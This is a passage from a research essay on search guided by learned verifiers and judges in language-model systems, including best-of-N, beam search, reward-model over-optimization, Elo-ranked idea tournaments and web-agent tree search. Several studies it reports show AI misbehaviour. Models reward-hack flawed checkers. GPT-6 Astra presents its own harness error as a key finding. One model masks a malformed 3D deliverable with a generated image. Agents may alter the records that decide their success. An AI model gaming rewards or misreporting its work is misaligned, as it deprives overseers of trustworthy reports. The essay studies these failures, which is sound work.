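| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The deficit at 32 solutions was much larger on hard problems than on easy ones. It was larger still on unfamiliar problems, though only slightly for the process verifier. This is a problem for beam search, which is meant to find solutions that the model would rarely produce by chance.

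Yu and colleagues also examined why searches with the outcome verifier failed. At each step, they had the model complete every partial solution several times, and they counted a partial solution as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, depending on the model and the problems, the system had valid partial solutions at some step and discarded all of them. In the rest, the model had failed to write a valid continuation. Giving the verifier more candidates didn't help, and sometimes lowered coverage.

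However, coverage favors repeated sampling. It counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is correct, even if nobody could pick out the correct one without the answer key. Independent solutions also tend to be more varied than solutions that have survived the same selection. As Yu and colleagues point out, coverage is the right measure when an exact checker makes the final choice, as in formal proof. Someone who needs one answer and has no checker needs a different measure.

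*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and its process verifier on 23 sets of mathematics problems, measuring the accuracy of the single answer the system submits. Best-of-N with eight solutions got 72.7% right. Beam search got about 72% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%, although both generated considerably more text. The extra computation brought no measurable gain, but the differences are too small to show that tree search is worse.

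For 79.8% of problems, at least one of the eight sampled solutions was correct, so the verifier often failed to pick a correct solution that was available. Its scores were also less reliable earlier in a solution, a weakness similar to one in Go networks. The scores' correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end, but only 0.37 ten steps earlier.

### How rare errors take over

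A simple calculation shows how a verifier can be right about almost every candidate and still ruin a large search. Suppose each solution that a model writes falls into one of three groups:

- 20% are correct and get a high score.
- 79% are wrong and get a low score.
- 1% are wrong but get the highest score of all.

Best-of-N succeeds if the sample contains at least one correct solution and none of the wrong solutions with top scores. The chance that *N* independent candidates include no top-scored wrong solution is 0.99^*N*. From this we subtract the chance that all of them are wrong with low scores, 0.79^*N*:

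*P(success) = 0.99^N − 0.79^N*

With an exact checker, the system only needs one correct solution, so its chance of success is 1 − 0.8^*N*.

| Candidates | Success with the learned verifier | Success with an exact checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 57% | 59% |
| 16 | 83% | 97% |
| 100 | 37% | nearly 100% |
| 500 | under 1% | nearly 100% |

The learned verifier works best with 14 candidates. After that, additional candidates are more likely to introduce a top-scored wrong solution than to supply the first correct one. Among 500 candidates we should expect about five such wrong solutions, and just one is enough to make the selected answer wrong. A better verifier delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. If only 0.1% of candidates were wrong with top scores, the success rate would fall below 1% at about 5,000 candidates instead of 500.

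The system's choices remain coherent in the weaker sense, because it always submits the solution with the highest score. With 500 candidates it finds higher-scoring solutions than with 16, but the verifier's score is no longer a good guide to correctness, so the system almost always submits a wrong answer.

Researchers call it over-optimization when a system optimizes a learned score so strongly that the quality it was supposed to measure declines. Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the standard demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller models to imitate its scores, and selected answers with the smaller models. As they selected more strongly, the large model's score for the selected answers first rose and then fell.

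### When more search still helps

The calculation assumed the worst kind of error, in which some wrong solutions score higher than every correct one. Random noise can be much less harmful. Suppose the true quality of solutions is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the verifier's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. This distribution has thin tails, so very large values are extremely rare.

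| Candidates | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 4.3 | 2.1 |

More search keeps finding better solutions, but the score increasingly overstates their quality. On average, half of the winner's score is luck. A user who took the score at face value would be too confident in the answer but still right to search more.

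Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked out which kind of behavior to expect. Best-of-N succeeds if the best score among the correct answers is higher than the best score among the wrong ones. When scores follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the highest of *n* scores is roughly

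*μ + σ√(2 ln n)*

The mean matters most in a small sample, but the second term keeps growing and eventually dominates. If correct and wrong answers have equally spread-out scores and correct answers have the higher mean, success approaches 100%, though much more slowly than with an exact checker. If wrong answers have the larger spread, success eventually approaches zero, even though correct answers score higher on average. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

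*n\* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )*

where *c* stands for correct and *w* for wrong. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, this happens at about 260 candidates. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.2, it takes about 270,000. A developer who has tested a verifier on a few dozen candidates may therefore have no idea how it will behave on thousands.

Yano and colleagues also examined real scores by applying six reward models to an existing collection of mathematics and programming answers, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, which can make the top-scoring answer more likely to be wrong as the number of candidates grows. With more candidates, accuracy rose and then fell in some settings, while in others it improved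 slowly or leveled off.

They also propose a way to stop in time. The system fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores it has seen, treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers, and stops sampling when the number of samples reaches the estimated *n\**. This needs no answer key. It improved accuracy where over-optimization occurred, and it also saved computation. But it relies on correct answers having higher scores on average, and the system can't check that without knowing some of the answers.

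Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about the same kind of noise. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, they calculate that a larger pool eventually makes beam search worse, even if correct and wrong candidates have equally noisy scores. Yano and colleagues assume that a fixed share of candidates is correct, but Dalal and colleagues assume that there is only one correct candidate, so enlarging the pool adds only wrong ones that might score highest by chance. They describe this as the hardest case for search, and it seems most relevant to problems that a model can barely solve.

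One experiment illustrates how much the verifier matters. It ran the same beam search with three models on 5,975 questions from ten subjects and changed only how partial answers were scored. With a process verifier, a beam width of 4 improved accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points over no search. Scoring by perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to the model that wrote it, left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered the others' by 3.9 and 5.4 points, though the results for wide beams varied a good deal between runs. The experiment didn't test beams wider than 4, so we don't know where the gains from the process verifier would have ended.

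### Errors that add up over a solution

Best-of-N uses the verifier once per solution, whereas beam search relies on it at every step. Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyze how this affects the risk in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. A wider search is more likely to include a partial solution that can still succeed, but it also includes more hopeless ones that might get a high score by accident. If the model is weak, most of the additional partial solutions are hopeless.

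The risk also grows with the number of steps. If a search has a 2% chance of losing all its promising partial solutions at each step, the chance that it still has one after 30 steps is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. Keeping more partial solutions reduces the risk at each step, because the search then loses every promising one only if several hopeless candidates outscore them all.

Joo and Klabjan address this by keeping high-scoring partial solutions that differ from one another. If the verifier overrates one type of argument, an ordinary beam search can fill up with versions of it, while a varied selection is likely to include other types. Their method improved on ordinary search with a process verifier by 17% to 35% on average, without retraining the model or the verifier.

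Tree search wastes some effort because it treats equivalent descriptions incoherently. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches explored "3 + 4 = 7" and "4 + 3 = 7" as separate steps. Verifiers also gave quite different scores to correct solutions of the same problem, especially when the problem was hard. These differences made the search jump between solutions and leave good ones unfinished.

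Merging steps with the same meaning, training the verifier to give steadier scores, and averaging several verifiers improved a search that always extends the most promising partial solution. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 82.4% to 85.2%, and it generated about a third as much text. Here the changes made the composite more consistent as well as more accurate. But averaging can't remove an error that all the verifiers share, and the same limit applies to averaging in AlphaZero's search.

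Even without these changes, Monte Carlo tree search did slightly better than best-of-N in this study, solving 37.4% of 500 MATH problems compared with 35.2%, but it generated about 24 times as much text. Tree search with a learned verifier can therefore still help, but the gains are often small for the extra computation, and they depend on how the search uses the verifier's scores.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect beam search to do better than best-of-N on long solutions. If a model has a 90% chance of choosing each correct step, it has only a 0.5% chance of completing 50 steps without an error, so best-of-N needs many attempts, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the solution. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a version of beam search can avoid this growth. It selects partial solutions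 by the probability that the model itself gives them, and uses a learned reward model only to choose among complete ones.

Their proof assumes that the model always assigns the beginning of the single best solution a clearly higher probability than any other beginning of the same length. Without this assumption, they construct a case in which a beam of width 1 discards the best solution at least 75% of the time, however many samples it takes. The assumption is plausible for problems the model can nearly solve, but much less plausible for hard problems where the model's most probable first steps are wrong. The poor results with perplexity suggest the assumption often fails in practice.

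Another remedy is to distrust high scores for unfamiliar answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this idea, known in reinforcement learning as pessimism, to best-of-N sampling. On GSM8K, ordinary best-of-N improved and then got worse as the number of samples grew, while the cautious version kept improving over the range tested. However, a system that is too cautious will also reject correct solutions that are unusual.

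### Why AlphaGo-style search failed at DeepSeek

While developing its R1 model, DeepSeek tried to apply AlphaZero's training loop, in which search and the evaluator improve each other, to written reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists the attempt among approaches that didn't work.

The developers had the model divide its answers into steps and used Monte Carlo tree search, guided by a value model they had trained beforehand, to look for solutions. They then trained both models on the results and repeated the process. They give two reasons why this didn't scale:

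1. A language model can continue a text in vastly more ways than a player can continue a chess game. The developers limited the number of continuations from each point, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions.
2. The value model guides every step, so its quality directly affects the quality of the answers. Training one that could judge individual steps proved difficult, which made it hard for the model to keep improving.

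The developers also tried process verifiers. They found it hard to define a single step and to determine whether a step was correct. Training a model to earn a high score from such a verifier also led to reward hacking, in which the model learned to get the score without doing the task well. They add that their failures don't prove either approach impossible, and that tree search can still help a finished model find answers.

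A simpler method worked. The model wrote complete solutions, and a program checked the final answers against the answer key or ran the model's code on test cases. R1-Zero, a version trained only this way, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school math competition. It learned to check its work and try other approaches within a single long answer, without a search tree or a learned verifier.

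Tree search can still be useful for training language models. In *DeepSearch*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) used it successfully by checking final answers. Their program builds a tree of partial solutions and gives each finished solution +1 if its answer is correct and −1 otherwise. It passes these values back through the steps that led to the solution, giving later steps more weight. If the search finds no correct solution, the program selects the wrong solution in which the model was most confident, so that training can correct it.

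After this training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks, a record for its size at the time. The training took less than a fifth of the computing time of longer training without tree search. The two projects differ too much for a clean comparison. Still, tree search seems to help train a reasoning model when real answers determine what it learns, as real results did for MuZero.

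### When a verifier trains the model

Training on a verifier's score is also a form of search, since the model tries many answers and becomes more likely to produce those that score well. Training can therefore exploit the verifier's errors more thoroughly than best-of-N. For example, if 1% of the model's answers are wrong but get top scores, the model can learn to produce such answers more often.

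Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors in training. They conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Suppose a verifier randomly accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *r* of correct ones. The average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers then shrinks from 1 to

*J = 1 − a − r*

If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, *J* is 0.7. Training still favors correct answers, but more weakly. The review describes an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which a Qwen model scored 72.0% on 500 MATH problems after training with reversed rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. Other models tolerated much less noise, and one collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong.

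Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues used simple arithmetic tasks and a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. Similar errors also occur when nobody plants them. Zhao and colleagues trained a model with a language-model judge that tended to approve answers that began the way reasoning typically does. In the end, 94% of the model's answers consisted of only the words "Thought Process:".

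A test on a fixed set of answers can therefore make a verifier look much safer than it is. Gupta and Joshi describe one process verifier that had withstood deliberate attacks but still failed when a model trained against it. Programs that compare final answers with a key also make mistakes, but on mathematics problems they rarely accept wrong answers. Most of their errors are rejections of correct answers in an unexpected format, which do less harm.

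The known repairs are limited. In one experiment, training a judge to reject phrases it had wrongly accepted prevented the collapses, but a new search still found phrases that it accepted 9% to 31% of the time. In the experiments with trigger words, Egashira and colleagues periodically replaced the faulty checker with a correct one. Using the correct checker at every tenth training step was enough when the fault had only stalled the model's progress. Preventing a collapse required it at every second step, and even then the model kept using the trigger. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, so other models may behave differently.

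*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why a correct check is hard to replace. It studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the kind of training used for R1, and derives the conditions under which a fixed, imperfect verifier's reward rises while correctness falls. It concludes that controlling this problem requires information about correctness from outside the verifier. Its own method gets this information by checking a sample of the model's answers. An answer key makes such checks easy in mathematics, but many of the tasks people would like to give to agents have no answer key.

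## Ranking research ideas: when a learned judge defines success

Nobody knows in advance which scientific hypotheses are true, and even experts disagree about which are worth testing. Systems that propose research ideas therefore usually use a language model to choose among them.

The best-known example is the AI co-scientist, which Google introduced in February 2025. It ranks hypotheses with Elo ratings, which are used in chess to measure players' strength from their game results. The rules of chess determine who wins each game, but in the co-scientist's tournament, a language model compares two hypotheses and picks the winner.

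### How the co-scientist ranks hypotheses

A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, such as finding existing drugs that might treat a form of leukemia. Several copies of Google's Gemini model then work on it, each with its own instructions:

1. Generation. One copy reads the literature and proposes hypotheses, partly by simulating a debate among experts.
2. Review. Another looks for errors and considers whether each hypothesis is new and testable.
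3. Comparison. A third copy judges hypotheses in pairs. For highly rated ones, it writes out a debate over several turns before choosing. For the rest, a single short comparison is enough.
4. Rating. Every hypothesis starts at 1,200 points, and the winner of each match takes points from the loser.
5. Evolution. Another copy combines, simplifies or extends the best hypotheses. The new versions join the pool alongside the originals and have to win matches of their own.
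6. Feedback. A last copy summarizes the criticisms that keep coming up, and the others receive this summary in the next round.

The standard Elo rule for updating the rating of A after a match against B is

*new R_A = R_A + K(S − E)*, where *E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))*

*S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, *E* is the chance of winning that the ratings predict, and *K* sets how much a rating can change. If both hypotheses have 1,200 points and *K* is 32, the winner moves to 1,216 and the loser to 1,184. The winner would gain more than 16 points if its opponent had started with a higher rating.

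The system can't compare every pair of hypotheses, so it is more likely to match similar ones and gives priority to new and highly rated ones. This saves computation, but it means the system compares some pairs much more often than others.

In board-game terms, the judge is the evaluator, and the search is the process of generating, comparing and revising hypotheses, which has no terminal state. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the system checks claims against the scientific literature and specialized databases, which can expose factual errors. But the literature can't show whether a new hypothesis is true, so the tournament can run indefinitely without reaching a result that corrects the judge.

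### How Google checked the ratings

The developers tested the ratings on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry with known answers. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions. This is good evidence that the ratings track correctness when a question has a settled answer that a well-read model can work out.

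They also found that, across 203 research goals, the highest ratings kept rising as the system used more computation. This is much weaker evidence, because the judge being tested also assigns the ratings. In a small study of 11 goals, experts on average preferred the system's output to that of other language models.

The laboratory results come from three projects:

- Leukemia. Specialists selected several drugs from the system's proposals, and some of them inhibited leukemia cells in the laboratory.
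- Liver scarring. Drugs aimed at targets that the system had proposed reduced scarring in human liver tissue grown in the laboratory.
- Bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had discovered, but not yet published, how a family of genetic elements spreads between bacterial species. The system put the same explanation at the top of its list. The team's earlier publications had already described part of the mechanism.

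These results show that the system can propose ideas worth testing, and the third is an impressive success for the ranking. But they provide little evidence on whether the ratings predict success in general, because the laboratories tested a few proposals that the system had ranked highly and experts had then selected. To find out whether hypotheses rated 1,400 do better than those rated 1,200, someone would have to test a sample of both.

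In May 2026, *Nature* published papers on the co-scientist and on Robin, a similar system from the research organization FutureHouse. Nature Asia's announcement, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), describes both as tools to assist researchers, not replace them. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people can mistake a testable proposal for a discovery unless they state exactly what the evidence supports. For example, a drug that inhibits leukemia cells in a dish may still fail in patients.

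### Three ideas in a cycle

Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each in 70% of matches. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle. A 70% win rate corresponds to a lead of 147 points, so A should be 147 points above B, and B 147 points above C. That would put A 294 points above C and predict that A beats C 84% of the time, but A wins only 30% of those matches.

A rating system still produces a ranking. The Bradley–Terry model, a common way to rate a complete set of results, uses the formula for *E* above and finds the ratings that make the results most likely. With those ratings, each idea's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

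If every pair meets equally often, each idea wins half its matches and all three ratings tie. Now suppose that A and B meet 40 times, while the other two pairs meet 10 times each:

- A wins 28 matches against B and 3 against C, or 31 out of 50.
- B wins 12 matches against A and 7 against C, or 19 out of 50.
- C wins 3 matches against B and 7 against A, or 10 out of 20.

With an average of 1,200, the fitted ratings are about 1,247 for A, 1,200 for C and 1,153 for B. The order is therefore A, C, B, although C beats A 70% of the time. A comes first because it has played most of its matches against the opponent it usually beats. A different schedule can put any of the three ideas on top:

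| Pair that meets four times as often | Fitted order |
|---|---|
| None | Three-way tie |
| A and B | A, C, B |
| B and C | B, A, C |
| C and A | C, B, A |

More matches don't solve the problem, because a tournament a thousand times as long with the same schedule would produce the same ratings, only more precisely. Unlike a longer search in AlphaZero, a longer tournament has no correct result to approach.

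When a system updates ratings after every match, the order of the matches matters too. Suppose three ideas start at 1,200, *K* is 32, and each pair meets once. A beats B, then B beats C, then C beats A. The final ratings are 1,200.8 for C, 1,200.7 for B and 1,198.5 for A. If the match between A and B comes last instead, with the same results, B ranks last. These differences are tiny but enough to determine a ranking.

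The system is a pure example of imposed coherence, because it follows a single ranking even though its judge's preferences form a cycle. But it is coherent only in the weaker sense, since nobody can state its goal without referring to the judge and the match schedule.

The schedule has this effect only when the judge's preferences don't fit a single scale. If they do, comparing some pairs more often only makes some ratings more precise than others. How much the problem matters in practice therefore depends on how often real judges' preferences are inconsistent.

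### How often language-model judges form cycles

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured this with AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model picks the better of two answers to an instruction. They compared three models' answers to the same instruction and checked whether the judge's preferences were transitive, so that if it preferred A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results to reduce the effect of answer order.

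GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive for about 4% of instructions when the three models being compared differed clearly in quality, and for about 8% when all three were similar. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% regardless of quality. That is only slightly more consistent than a judge that tossed a coin for every pair, which would be non-transitive 25% of the time because two of the eight possible patterns of wins are cycles. Changing the order of the answers reversed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences for more than 96% of instructions.

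Position bias can't explain all the cycles, because GPT-4-Turbo also produced some when the order of the answers made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge applies different criteria in different comparisons. A simple example shows how even sensible criteria can have this effect. Suppose a judge prefers whichever idea is better on at least two of three criteria, and ranks the ideas as follows:

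| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | A | B | C |
| Testability | B | C | A |
| Impact | C | A | B |

Suppose a judge compares three research ideas in pairs on novelty, impact and testability, and prefers the idea that is better on at least two of the three. Idea A beats B on novelty and impact, B beats C on novelty and testability, and C beats A on testability and impact. The judge makes no mistake in any single comparison, but there is no best idea because each one loses to another.

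These findings raise two concerns about idea tournaments. First, cycles were most common among answers of similar quality, and a tournament that concentrates on the leading candidates will compare many close rivals. Second, asking the judge to reason before choosing reduced position bias but increased the number of non-transitive preferences, so a debate before each decision won't necessarily help. However, Xu and colleagues tested only two judges, both from 2023, and the better one was far more consistent, so current models may well produce fewer cycles.

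Xu and colleagues also found good reasons to use tournaments. Many rankings of AI models compare each model only with one fixed opponent. When they tried each of 20 models as that opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. A tournament in which every model met every other, with Bradley–Terry ratings, was more reliable. Its ranking correlated 96.4% with one based on human votes, compared with 95.0% for the fixed-opponent method. Averaging the judge's preferences over all the instructions left no cycles among the models.

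Imposing coherence can therefore make a judge's verdicts more accurate as well as more consistent. But an AI model's rating averages its answers to many instructions, while a hypothesis is a single item that may be compared with others only a few times. Xu and colleagues could also check their ranking against an independent one based on human votes, and nobody has an independent ranking for new hypotheses.

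Later systems still rely on similar judges. *EvoScientist* (2026) evaluates its research ideas by asking Gemini 3 Flash to compare them in pairs for novelty, feasibility, relevance and clarity. It runs each comparison in both orders, which reduces position bias but can't prevent cycles caused by conflicting criteria. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that the quality of language-model judges varies a lot between tasks. When they review papers, they give more weight to technical validity and less to novelty than experts do. A judge with that bias could rank ideas without cycles and still consistently favor the wrong ones.

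### Ideas judged before and after execution

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether promising ideas turn out well. In an earlier study, experts rated ideas for research on language models without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them, and gave the AI ideas higher scores. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI system wrote 4,000 rough ideas for each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a Swiss tournament, which pairs entries with similar records. Its method was similar to the co-scientist's but simpler.

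Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. They assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics. Each researcher had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and spent 103 hours on average. A group of 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows average scores out of 10:

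| Measure | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution and lower on all four afterward. Their scores also fell significantly more on every measure. The human ideas' final lead is less certain, because it isn't statistically significant when each idea counts once. Scores before execution predicted scores afterward poorly, and for AI ideas, excitement scores before and after execution were negatively correlated.

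Worse execution doesn't seem to explain the difference. Reviewers gave both groups nearly the same scores for following the original idea and for code quality, although the researchers spent about 19 fewer hours on the average AI idea. In six AI projects, they used an automatic evaluation instead of the planned study with human participants, which made the work less convincing. Leaving out those six projects didn't change the conclusions.

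The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. Before execution, reviewers often assumed a method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Afterward, they could see whether it worked, and they noticed problems such as missing comparisons with simpler methods or heavy computing requirements. One AI proposal for making language models more empathetic was hardly better than simply asking the model for empathy.

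Selection may also have contributed. The AI system chose its ideas from thousands of candidates because a judge scored them highly, and strong selection on an imperfect score tends to favor ideas that the score overrates. The study wasn't designed to test this. The ideas were also limited to prompting techniques, and the AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

The judges in both rounds were people, so the results aren't direct evidence about language-model judges. They do show that predicting which ideas will work is hard even for experts. If experts can't do it, their approval of a tournament's winners is weak evidence that the tournament selects ideas that work.

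### Models that prefer their own work

The research organization Epoch AI tested whether newer models could do its own staff's work, including planning and carrying out research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

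This preference is more damaging to an idea tournament than an occasional cycle. Suppose a scientist enters a hypothesis in a tournament whose judge favors text like the judge's own output. The scientist's idea will lose matches that it should win, and longer debates or more matches won't help if every decision has the same bias. The resulting ranking may contain no cycles, so checking for them won't reveal the problem.

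Epoch's staff graded the work by hand against the organization's own standard, so they may have favored its house style somewhat. But some of the failures had little to do with taste. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment from an earlier round of tests in which GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for other models' answers too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

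Other attempts to automate judgment have had similar difficulties. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that opens freelance work in the appropriate software, inspects it as a client would, and decides whether a client would accept it. But the organization concluded that human judges are still necessary. In one bathroom design project, GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed 3D model along with an attractive picture it had made with an image generator, so a judge that looked only at the picture would have overrated the work.

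AI reviewers of scientific papers have a similar weakness. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that one such reviewer's scores "cannot be trusted in isolation". Reviewers who could also examine the files behind AI-written papers found three kinds of failure.

### Correction by slow tests

Defenders of idea tournaments can reply that the language model acting as judge only has to choose which ideas to test first, and that later evidence will correct its mistakes. Scientists run experiments, other laboratories try to replicate the results, and users abandon tools that don't work.

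There is good evidence that models can use such corrections well. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model repeatedly designed experiments, received the results and decided what to try next, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computation for experiments as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

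But Sherburn gave the models both the problem and the measure of success. Choosing the problem is closer to what an idea tournament does, and models seem to be worse at it. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

Feedback from experiments doesn't guarantee success either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models hadn't seen. The agents could run real experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but the best attempt achieved only 15% of the paper's improvement. Owen and Bye add in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise". In Go, the rules turn a finished game into a number that the program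 can't misread, but someone has to interpret the result of an experiment. If the model that ran the experiment also interprets the result, it can take its own mistake for a discovery, as GPT-6 Astra did.

External tests are also slow and rare, while an idea tournament can make thousands of comparisons before the first experiment is finished. AlphaGo Zero finished millions of games within days, whereas Si and colleagues obtained 43 results from projects of up to three months each. At 103 hours per idea, carrying out all 4,000 rough ideas for one topic would take about 200 years of full-time work. Replication usually comes even later, and most published findings are never directly replicated.

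How quickly a judge's mistakes can be corrected depends on the field. A program can often test an idea for a faster algorithm within minutes, and Si and colleagues point out that search has worked well in coding and mathematics by building on such results. Users can also correct a judge quickly when good work is easy to recognize. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. But it may take years to learn whether a hypothesis about a disease helps patients.

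Slow tests also correct only some of the judge's mistakes. Laboratories mostly test highly ranked ideas, so they can discover that the judge overrated one of them, but they rarely test the good ideas it ranked near the bottom. A laboratory could test a few low-ranked ideas at random, much as AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to its search. This would also show how well the ratings predict success, but the laboratory would probably use some of its limited time on bad ideas.

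Si and colleagues suggest training a model on the outcomes of past research to predict which new ideas will work. The model would learn from real results, much as AlphaZero's evaluator learns from finished games, and could score ideas in a tournament immediately. But research supplies far fewer outcomes than self-play, and published papers tend to leave out failures. A tournament would also tend to pick ideas that the model overrates, and exposing them would still take an experiment.

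## Agents on websites and computers: when actions can change the test

Agents that use websites and computers get much faster feedback than systems that rank research ideas. A click leads to a real page within seconds, so a search can compare actions by trying them. But the new page rarely shows whether the task is finished, and the agent can't undo every action. The agent may also be able to change the files or records that determine whether it has succeeded, which a Go program can't do.

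### Tree search on web pages

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, gave web agents a tree search and tested it on copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites. A typical instruction is to find the cheapest red Toyota under $2,000. Each task comes with a test that checks the result, but the search doesn't use it. A prompted language model, GPT-4o, scores the pages instead:

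1. Scoring. GPT-4o reads the instruction, looks at screenshots of the pages so far, and judges whether the agent has succeeded, is on the right track, or has failed. These answers count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The program asks 20 times and takes the average.
2. Proposing. GPT-4o writes 20 suggestions for the next action, and the program keeps up to five of the most common.
3. Branching. The program carries out each of these actions and adds the resulting pages to a queue. Pages reached from a high-scoring page go to the front.
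4. Backtracking. The program takes the first page in the queue, which may belong to an earlier branch, and starts again from there.

If 8 of the 20 answers are "succeeded", 6 are "on the right track" and 6 are "failed", the page scores (8 + 3 + 0)/20 = 0.55. The search ends when a page scores above a threshold or the program has examined 20 pages. The agent then goes to the page with the highest score.

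To return to an earlier page, the program resets the whole website and repeats every action that led there, because a browser's back button can lose typed text and the scroll position.

The search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a set of 910 tasks that involve images, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on the 812 tasks of WebArena. These rates are now mainly of historical interest, but the researchers also varied the evaluator on 200 of the tasks, and that comparison is still useful:

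| Evaluator used in the search | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (no search) | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one answer per page | 28.5% |
| LLaVA, a weaker model, 20 answers per page | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, 20 answers per page | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's own test | 43.5% |

Averaging 20 answers accounts for most of the gain, much as averaging many positions helps AlphaZero. The search produced about two-thirds as much improvement with the learned evaluator as with the real test. Even with the real test, the agent failed more than half of the tasks, partly because it could take only five actions and the test gives no credit for partial progress.

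The search also made the agents' behavior more consistent. Koh and colleagues report that agents without search often undo their own work or get stuck in loops. In one task, the agent had to add two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. Without search, it added the first, went back to the homepage and got lost. With search, it tried several routes, dropped those that failed and found the second item. This looks like imposed coherence, although the evidence is a few examples rather than a measured rate of loops.

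Tree search also did better than making several complete attempts and choosing the one with the highest score. That method leveled off at about 30%. In written mathematics, tree search had little or no advantage over a similar method. One likely reason is that a website responds to each action, so the search can use the action's actual result. The web agent is the reverse of MuZero, because it observes the real consequences of its actions but relies on a learned model to judge them.

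### What a board game supplies

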